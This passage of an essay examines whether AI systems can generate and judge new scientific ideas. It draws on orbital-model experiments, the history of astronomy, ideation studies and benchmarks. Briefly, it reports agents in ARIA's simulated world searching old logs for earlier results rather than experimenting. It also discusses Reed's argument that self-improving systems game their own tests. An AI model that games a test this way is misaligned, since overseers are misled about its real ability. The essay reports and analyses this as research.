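Data can also fit a theory without leading a learner to it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network of the kind used in language models on the simulated orbits of planets in many solar systems. It predicted orbits accurately, even in systems it had not seen. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. This should have been easy if it had learned Newton's theory, but its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity, and the law differed between sets of solar systems.

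*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found that the outcome depends on a few assumptions built into the network. The earlier network divided space into 7,000 strips in each direction and treated neighbouring strips as unrelated, so it never learned an accurate map. Liu and colleagues gave their network continuous coordinates and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions the network could see. With a long history, it fitted an ellipse to the whole path and continued the curve, as Kepler might have done. With only the most recent positions, it computed something like Newton's forces.

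Both networks predict the orbits, so the orbits alone do not favour either. Newton's version is better because forces also explain tides and cannonballs. Liu and colleagues knew this in advance and chose a restriction that suits Newton's laws, under which the next position depends only on the last two. A machine exploring an unknown science would have to find the right restriction itself.

The number of bits needed to describe a theory, *k*, depends on the reasoner as well as on the theory. If one mind's concepts let it describe the true theory in 70 bits and another's need 100, the first mind can reach even odds with 30 fewer bits of evidence. A stronger reasoner could gain most from having such concepts, which fits Levin's idea of a built-in language in which good ideas are short. But concepts can also mislead by making a false theory short. Kepler first tried to explain the sizes of the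 planets' orbits by fitting the five regular solids, such as the cube and the tetrahedron, between them. He thought the theory was beautiful, but it was wrong by about 10%.

### Judging a theory before the data arrive

In the same interview, Tao points out that a better theory can at first make worse predictions. Copernicus put the Sun at the centre in 1543 but kept circular orbits, and Tao says his system was simpler than Ptolemy's Earth-centred one but much less accurate. Astronomers had spent more than a thousand years adjusting Ptolemy's system to fit the data. Some historians, however, consider the two systems about equally accurate and complicated. Either way, someone who ranked theories only by how well they fitted the data had no good reason to switch. The advantage of the Sun-centred system became clear only after Kepler replaced the circles with ellipses in 1609.

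To discover that Mars's orbit is an ellipse, Kepler needed Tycho Brahe's observations, which were about ten times as precise as any earlier ones. Kepler's best circular model for Mars differed from Brahe's positions by up to 8 arcminutes (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree). Older observations were often wrong by about 10 arcminutes, so they would have hidden this difference. A superintelligence in ancient Alexandria could have thought of ellipses, which Greek mathematicians had studied, but it could not have learned from the records of the time that Mars followed one.

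The wait was even longer for the Greek astronomer Aristarchus's proposal, made in the third century BC, that the Earth goes round the Sun. Critics replied that the stars should then seem to shift during the year. They do, but they are so far away that even the nearest shifts by less than 1/3600 of a degree, and astronomers didn't measure such a shift until the 1830s. In the meantime, the evidence favored the critics even though the theory was right.

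People who backed Copernicus early therefore had to judge what his theory might become. It explained that Mars sometimes seems to move backwards because the Earth overtakes it, and it had errors that a later change might remove. This kind of judgement is a large part of scientific insight, and it isn't easy to train, because the reward may come long after the scientist's death. Patel suggests people cannot describe it well enough to build it into a training method. Tao thinks whether an idea proves fruitful also depends on what others later do with it, so nobody can grade the idea in isolation.

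Nor is such judgement always reliable. Kepler's third law, which relates the time a planet takes to go round the Sun to its distance from it, rested on only six planets. In the eighteenth century, Johann Bode popularised a rule that the planets' distances follow a simple doubling pattern, and it rested on the same six. Later discoveries tested both:

| | Uranus | Neptune |
|---|---|---|
| Distance by Bode's rule (Earth = 1) | 19.6 | 38.8 |
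| Actual distance | 19.2 | 30.1 |
| Period by Kepler's law, in years | 84 | 165 |
| Actual period, in years | 84 | 165 |

When astronomers found Uranus in 1781, and then Ceres in the gap between Mars and Jupiter, Bode's rule looked like a great discovery. Neptune showed that it was a coincidence. A stronger reasoner could have been suspicious earlier, because Newton's theory explained Kepler's law and nobody could explain Bode's rule. But before Newton, it would have been much harder to tell which pattern was a coincidence.

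### What else limits progress

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei applies an idea from economics to these questions. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it has run out of planes, more pilots are of little use. He proposes considering the *marginal returns to intelligence* in the same way, by asking how much more intelligence would help with a given task. He names five things that can slow or limit a very intelligent system: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, problems that are inherently complex, the laws of physics, and human constraints such as the rules for clinical trials.

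His example of a lack of data is particle physics, where physicists have invented many theories but have too few relevant accelerator measurements to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do much better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

In biology, he thinks more talent could make major discoveries at least ten times as frequent. About one such discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives much of the field's progress. The gene-editing method CRISPR came from a part of the bacterial immune system that biologists had known about since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. He also notes that the same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. That evidence is mixed, because successful researchers also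 get more money, better equipment and more assistants.

Amodei predicts that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. He is very sceptical of fitting 100 years into one, because some experiments have to follow others and cells can only grow so fast. The part of a task that can't be sped up limits how much faster the whole task can get. The supplement by Yudkowsky and Soares describes a three-hour shopping trip with two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the whole trip still takes an hour and 12 minutes, which is only two and a half times as fast. Similarly, if a tenth of a research project is waiting that nobody can shorten, infinitely fast thought can speed up the project by at most a factor of ten.

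Yudkowsky and Soares accept that experiments would slow down even very intelligent systems, but they argue that better reasoning can reduce the waiting. A good reasoner might notice that old data already answer a question, find a quicker test, or run many experiments at once. Suppose that one of 1,024 hypotheses is right and each yes-or-no experiment takes two weeks. Testing the hypotheses one at a time could take nearly 40 years. Ten experiments that each split the list in half would take 20 weeks, or two weeks if all ten could run at once. A mind that ran a million times faster than ours would still have to wait two weeks for a two-week cell culture, and would experience the wait as 38,000 years. Choosing experiments well can therefore save more time than thinking faster, although real experiments seldom divide the possibilities as neatly as in this example.

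### Limits set by chaos

Some questions stay hard even when the laws are known and the data are good. In a *chaotic* system, small errors grow exponentially. Amodei mentions the three-body problem, which involves predicting how three objects move under one another's gravity, and says that even an extremely powerful AI could predict such systems only slightly further ahead than people can now.

The solar system behaves like this over very long periods. In 1989, the astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated that an error in the Earth's position grows about tenfold every ten million years. An error of 15 metres today becomes 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, after 100 million years, which makes the prediction worthless. Measuring the position a thousand times as precisely would extend the prediction by only 30 million years. A better reasoner with the same measurements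 could not extend it at all, because the measurements don't contain the extra digits needed.

Chaos limits prediction much more than explanation. Laskar could explain why nobody can predict where the Earth will be in 200 million years. A reasoner can also often predict a chaotic system's averages, just as we know that July will be warmer than January in London without knowing the weather on any particular day. It could also look for ways to keep a system out of its chaotic range.

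### Which ideas thought alone can reach

A strong enough reasoner might propose any of the hypotheses below without new experiments, but they differ in what it would take to find out whether they are true.

| Kind of hypothesis | Example | What can validate it |
|---|---|---|
| A consequence of known laws | Black holes, from general relativity | Calculation, as far as the laws hold |
| An explanation of recorded observations | Mercury's orbit | Existing records, if rival theories disagree about them |
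| A new use for a known mechanism | Gene editing with CRISPR | Usually a fairly quick laboratory test |
| A choice between theories that fit all the data so far | Theories of particle physics | New instruments |
| A fact that nobody has recorded | A new drug's effects after ten years | Observation, and often a long wait |
| The distant future of a chaotic system | The Earth's position in 200 million years | Nothing in advance |

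In the first three rows, a stronger reasoner could gain the most by thinking. These rows include a good deal of medicine and engineering, and any overlooked connections between fields. In the next two rows, being cleverer could not make up for missing measurements, whether the reasoner thought as we do or in an entirely different way.

A superhuman reasoner could still move questions up the table over time by inventing new techniques. Amodei quotes the biologist Sydney Brenner, who said that scientific progress depends on new techniques, new discoveries and new ideas, "probably in that order". But techniques themselves start as ideas. Physicists could not have used a pendulum to measure how gravity slows clocks, and they now measure it routinely because others worked out how to keep time with atoms. A reasoner that was better at inventing instruments would eventually have evidence that people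 lack, and some of its ideas might then look like a new kind of insight even though they came from having more evidence.

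## How good AI systems are at proposing and choosing scientific ideas

In early 2025, people still debated whether a language model had ever produced a new insight. A sceptic in one online discussion cared about whether a model could produce and recognise insights unaided, about as often as human scientists do. The sceptic thought the answer to the original question was trivially yes, since even a random-word generator would produce an insight eventually. Another participant had got useful ideas from models, but rarely, and only after doing 90% of the work of setting up the problem. Someone else asked why models had not solved any open mathematical problems, where a proof checker could immediately confirm a solution.

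The AI proofs of 2026 have answered the question about mathematics. But it is still true, as someone replied in the same discussion, that a checker can confirm a proof but can't be used to judge whether a new framework, such as probability theory, is worth having.

A machine made laboratory discoveries long before language models existed. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes Adam, a robot that he and his colleagues built to study yeast genes. Adam stored rival hypotheses as statements in logic, chose and ran experiments to distinguish between them, and updated the probability of each. It both generated and validated ideas, but only ideas it could express in the language its builders had given it.

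### When researchers carried out the ideas

The best-known direct comparison of human and AI research ideas is *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), by Chenglei Si and colleagues. They recruited more than 100 researchers who study how computers process language. Some wrote proposals, and others rated human and AI proposals without knowing which were which. The AI system, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, looked up related papers, generated 4,000 rough ideas on each topic, discarded duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament.

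Reviewers gave the AI ideas an average of 5.6 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.8, though they considered the AI ideas slightly less feasible. Only about 200 of the 4,000 rough ideas the system produced on a topic were distinct.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si's team randomly assigned human and AI ideas to 43 experts. Each expert spent more than 100 hours carrying out one idea and wrote a short paper about it, which other experts reviewed blind. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports how the average scores changed between the proposals and the finished papers.

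| Score | Change for AI ideas | Change for human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before the experiments, reviewers expected the AI ideas to be more effective, scoring them 6.00 against 4.83 for the human ideas. After the experiments, the AI ideas scored 4.13 and the human ideas 4.78. The study shows that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas much more than the human ones, but it does not show that the human ideas were better, because the final difference could easily be chance.

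Si's team ruled out the explanation that the experts had changed the AI ideas more than the human ones. A more likely reason is that readers of a proposal have to guess how the experiments will turn out, and language models are good at writing proposals that sound as if they will work. The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, because failing doesn't make an idea less new. Perhaps some of the AI proposals sounded more original than they were, which became obvious once someone turned them into working methods.

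The study covered one field and a model from 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated it with models from late 2026. Most newer studies generate proposals but don't carry them out. For *InsightPro*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) condensed 256,227 AI papers into short statements of findings and unsolved problems, and had five models use them to propose research in 38 areas. The proposals scored higher for novelty and importance than those of earlier AI systems. But two language models did the scoring, and Si's results give reason to doubt such scores even when experts give them.

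Rating ideas one at a time can also hide repetition. If a model proposes the same idea to a thousand users, each may find it original. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) therefore compares the full range of AI ideas with the range found in published papers. This is a better test of whether models propose different ideas from people, although published ideas have already gone through a good deal of selection, unlike a model's first suggestions.

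### Choosing the next experiment

Researchers use the term *research taste* for the ability to make good decisions when nobody can look up the right answer. It includes choosing which problem to work on and how to approach it.

In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 works on problems it is given. On eight open-ended tasks in AI research, the model designed experiments for a fixed coding agent to run and drew conclusions from the results. Compared with the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts, Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power, so it needed about 43% as much to get equally far. Jaffe and Sherburn also found that this kind of efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

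A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reported results that seem to contradict this. Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

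Both results can be true because the two tests measure different parts of research. In TasteVal, somebody else had chosen the problem, and each experiment gave the model feedback on its last decision. At Epoch, a model had to decide for itself whether a first attempt was good enough and which findings deserved a reader's attention, and nothing corrected its mistakes. Reusing existing ideas may be an advantage in TasteVal, since the easiest way to make progress on a well-defined problem is often to try what has worked elsewhere. We would learn more from tasks on which every known approach fails.

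Some tests try to measure AI systems' judgement directly by comparing it with experts' judgement. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, all written with the help of Claude Opus 4.6. Experienced researchers chose the better proposal in each pair, and Anthropic estimates that another researcher would agree with the benchmark 77% of the time. With so few pairs, a model's score has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

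According to *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, Anthropic also compared human researchers' next steps in real research sessions with steps that a model proposed. Judges preferred the model's step in 50% of cases for Claude Opus 4.7 and 60% for Claude Mythos. This suggests that models have caught up with researchers at proposing steps that look sensible, but it doesn't show whether those steps would have led to useful results. Si's reviewers also preferred AI ideas before anyone carried them out, but not afterwards.

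### Models that have never read the answer

To test whether a model can reach a new hypothesis, we need a question whose answer we know but the model's training data doesn't contain. We might wait decades to learn whether a model's answer to an open question was right, and the training data almost certainly covers any famous discovery. Training a model only on texts from before the discovery avoids both problems. It also puts the model in roughly the position of the people who made the discovery, so a success would show that it could get from the evidence of the time to the new idea.

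Hiding the names in a question does not work nearly as well. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an experiment in which a 20-billion-parameter model had to say which of two rival explanations reinterpreted a theory. Three of the cases were historical, such as Einstein's relativity against Lorentz's aether, and two were invented. The model was right 87% of the time when it saw the usual terms and 48% of the time, no better than chance, when the researchers had renamed them. The exception was relativity, where the model scored 100% in both versions because the theory's algebra is recognisable whatever the symbols are called.

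Memory probably explains much of the drop, but not all of it, because accuracy also fell, from 83% to 25%, on the two invented episodes, which the model could not have remembered. Renaming a theory's terms removes some of their meaning as well as the clues to its identity, so a human physicist might struggle with the renamed version too.

Hassabis proposed a cleaner test in February 2026. Researchers would train a model only on texts written up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. 张 (2026) reports in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* that several teams have tried something similar. Michael Hla trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on texts from before 1900, hoping it would produce quantum mechanics and relativity. He described observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and gave it the thought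 experiment about a lift that helped Einstein towards general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it did not develop the suggestion. In most attempts it only imitated the language of old physics books.

Nick Levine and colleagues trained talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model, on texts from before 1931. *Introducing talkie* proposes testing such models on inventions and ideas that came soon afterwards, including Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. But 张 reports that the model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, because old documents often carry wrong dates and digital copies contain later material. If the model had already read about the helicopter in a modern editor's footnote, proposing one would not be a discovery.

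Even when the training data is dated perfectly, a model's failure to make a discovery is hard to interpret. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained on astronomy in which the Earth stands still at the centre. The model occasionally produced fragments about a moving Earth, but never a coherent argument for one. It had only 110 million parameters and learned from about 30 million tokens, roughly the length of 250 books, so it could barely keep an explanation consistent for several sentences. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about whether a more capable model could discover the Sun-centred system.

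The strongest models owe much of their ability to the vast amount of text written since the discoveries in question, and nobody can reliably remove those discoveries from that text. Researchers have therefore run the cleanest test only on much weaker models so far.

One way around this is to withhold a single concept instead of a whole century. *Nothing from Something* (Zeng, Griffiths and Lake, 2026) tested whether language models about the size of GPT-2, a 2019 model, could discover zero from arithmetic that did not include it. None could, whether or not they had first been trained on ordinary language. They improved substantially after tens or hundreds of examples with zero, and the earlier language training roughly halved the number they needed. However, whoever first used zero as a number had no such examples to learn from.

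Another way is to put AI agents in a simulated world with hidden rules, which they have to work out by experiment. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, does this with current agents. No textbook contains the rules, so even the strongest models can be tested this way. In early runs, some agents searched old logs for the results of previous attempts instead of experimenting. The designers of such a world decide what kinds of rule it can have, so it tests discovery only within limits that people have set.

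Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that language models would fail the general relativity test for a deeper reason than size. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, distinguishes deduction, which draws consequences from premises, and induction, which generalises from many cases, from *abduction*, which proposes a new hypothesis to explain an observation. His argument is roughly this:

1. Einstein had too few observations to reach general relativity by induction.
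2. He could not have deduced its axioms, because axioms are where deduction starts.
3. He therefore needed abduction, which Einstein himself described as a jump from experience to axioms.
4. Language models are good at induction and increasingly good at deduction, but have no mechanism for abduction.
5. They therefore could not have made this discovery, although they might have worked out its consequences from Einstein's assumptions.

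Step 4 is the doubtful one. A model that guesses why a program has crashed is proposing a hypothesis to explain an observation, and models do this routinely. Zahavy must mean that they cannot do it when the hypothesis needs assumptions that the existing theory rules out. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) considers the same problem using the example of Max Planck, who proposed that matter exchanges energy with light only in amounts of *hν*, a constant times the light's frequency. Classical physics did not allow for that assumption, so it was a transformation in Boden's sense. The failures of the historical models fit Zahavy's view, but they could also be explained by those models being too weak.

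The mathematical results are some evidence against his view. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist quoted by 张, regards the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture as real conceptual progress because the AI introduced small new abstractions instead of searching by brute force. But he says the AI still drew on ideas in the literature and made no leap like Einstein's.

### Whether judgement is the bottleneck

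Language models can easily produce thousands of ideas, so some people think the hard part is now picking out the few good ones. One of them built a simple program in 2025 to test this. A model proposed three solutions to a problem such as climate change, chose the most interesting, wrote three variations on it, and continued this way for ten rounds. It never arrived at a great idea. The program's builder blamed the model's judgement but admitted that the ideas it chose from were not great either.

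A small calculation helps separate the two explanations. Suppose the quality of a model's ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A judge scores each idea with some random error and picks the highest-scoring one. If the errors have a standard deviation of *s*, the average quality of the judge's picks equals the average quality of a perfect judge's picks divided by √(1 + *s*²).

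| Number of ideas | Poor judge (*s* = 3) | Fair judge (*s* = 1) | Perfect judge (*s* = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

A poor judge with a million ideas does no better than a perfect judge with ten. On these assumptions, generating more ideas helps very little without good judgement, which fits the bottleneck view. But a generator whose average idea was one standard deviation better would add 1 to every number in the table. For the poor judge, that helps about as much as going from ten ideas to a million. So the quality of ideas may still be a bottleneck, even though their number is not.

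The calculation also shows why promising ideas disappoint. On average, the fair judge's favourite among 1,000 ideas has a score of 4.6 but a quality of only 2.3, so half of its apparent advantage disappears when somebody tests it. Something similar may have happened in Si's study if the AI system's ranking and the human reviewers favoured the same superficial features.

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect many failures for each success. It places discoveries on a frontier of statements that the training data make plausible but do not settle. Suppose every statement on the frontier has between a 1% and a 20% chance of being true, given the data. A model that makes such statements will then produce, on average, between four and 99 falsehoods for every discovery. A model that never made a false statement of this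 kind would never make a discovery. Choosing more carefully from the same data cannot bring the average below four, so to do better the model needs something beyond those data, such as an experiment.

People are poor judges of untested ideas too. When Si's team split its reviewers into two groups, the groups agreed only 56% of the time about which ideas were among the best or the worst, where guessing would give 50%. If judgement is a bottleneck for AI, it is also one for human science, which has relied on experiments to make up for it. Good scientists also seem to be good at judging which puzzles deserve years of effort, a skill that none of the benchmarks above measures. Planck, for example, already had a formula that fitted the measurements well, but he went on to ask what it meant.

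### Ideas that nobody has checked

AI systems can now carry a project from the first idea to a finished manuscript, which makes checking their work more important. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called FARS that produced 100 papers in 228 hours. At the pace of Si's experts, one person would need more than 10,000 hours, or about five working years, to carry out 100 ideas by hand. Kong and colleagues also found that generated ideas often get worse when somebody implements them. As of June 2026, when their survey ends, fully automated systems did not consistently reach the standard of major conferences.

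Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined what material is available for checking the results of 24 research systems, mostly in computing. The code is public for 20 of them, but the random seeds or records needed to reproduce a run are public for only nine. Only nine have a reported method for checking that their ideas were new.

Nine systems also used the results of their experiments to decide what to do next, as a scientist would. In seven of these, the check was only a mechanical rerun, and in one it relied on the developers' own claims. The only system whose check had outside validation predates language-model agents. Ding and colleagues warn that their coders agreed less about novelty checks than about released files. Missing records make it hard to tell an insight from a lucky run, though they do not make a result false.

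Asking a model to check its own work has not filled this gap. In tests of ChemCrow, a chemistry system based on GPT-4, GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones. Physical experiments are a better check, but someone still has to interpret the results correctly. Researchers reported that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, had made dozens of inorganic compounds, but other scientists later questioned whether the compounds had been identified correctly.

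### Getting better only at what can be scored

AI systems now do part of the research that improves AI, and many people expect this to lead quickly to systems that are superhuman at everything. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, disagrees. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems become good at what they practise.
2. For most tasks, companies have text about the task but no record of people doing it, as if they had to train a chess program on commentary instead of games.
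3. Learning more from each example does not help when there are no examples.
4. Simulations do not help either, because an automated researcher cannot tell whether it has improved at a task it does not yet understand. Some information, such as what buyers will prefer, does not even exist until people act.
5. An isolated system that improves itself will therefore get better at its own tests without necessarily getting better at the things they stand for.

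The title refers to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. Reed's example is a programming benchmark on which the software's maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted. Epoch's results provide another example, since Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on its index of benchmarks but were 17 points apart on real work.

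Reed considers several replies to his argument. The most important is that a system might learn how to learn, and so master unfamiliar tasks quickly. He answers that nobody could develop such a method without a wide variety of real problems to try it on. This answer is less convincing for science than for business or politics, because centuries of published experiments offer a wide variety of problems with known answers. Researchers could hide the answers from one science while a system practised on the others, though they would have to prevent the leaks that spoiled the historical tests.

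Science also has a more dependable source of feedback than most activities. King remarks that nature is honest, meaning that experimental results may be noisy but are not deliberately misleading. A system connected to a robotic laboratory could practise on real chemistry without needing customers. Reed could accept this, because he holds that systems need contact with the world, and a laboratory provides it. But the system could practise only as fast as the experiments ran, and it would be rewarded only for ideas that an experiment can score within days. It would get no reward for proposing a theory like Aristarchus's, whose decisive measurement came some two thousand years later.

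Researchers could test the first step of Reed's argument most directly. Opus 5.5 is better than the experts' best attempts at choosing experiments in AI research, a field in which models get plenty of practice and quick scores. If it also chose experiments well in a branch of biology where it had practised very little, research taste would be at least partly a general skill, and Reed's argument would be much weaker. If it did no better there than a beginner, his view that progress comes one field at a time would look much more likely.
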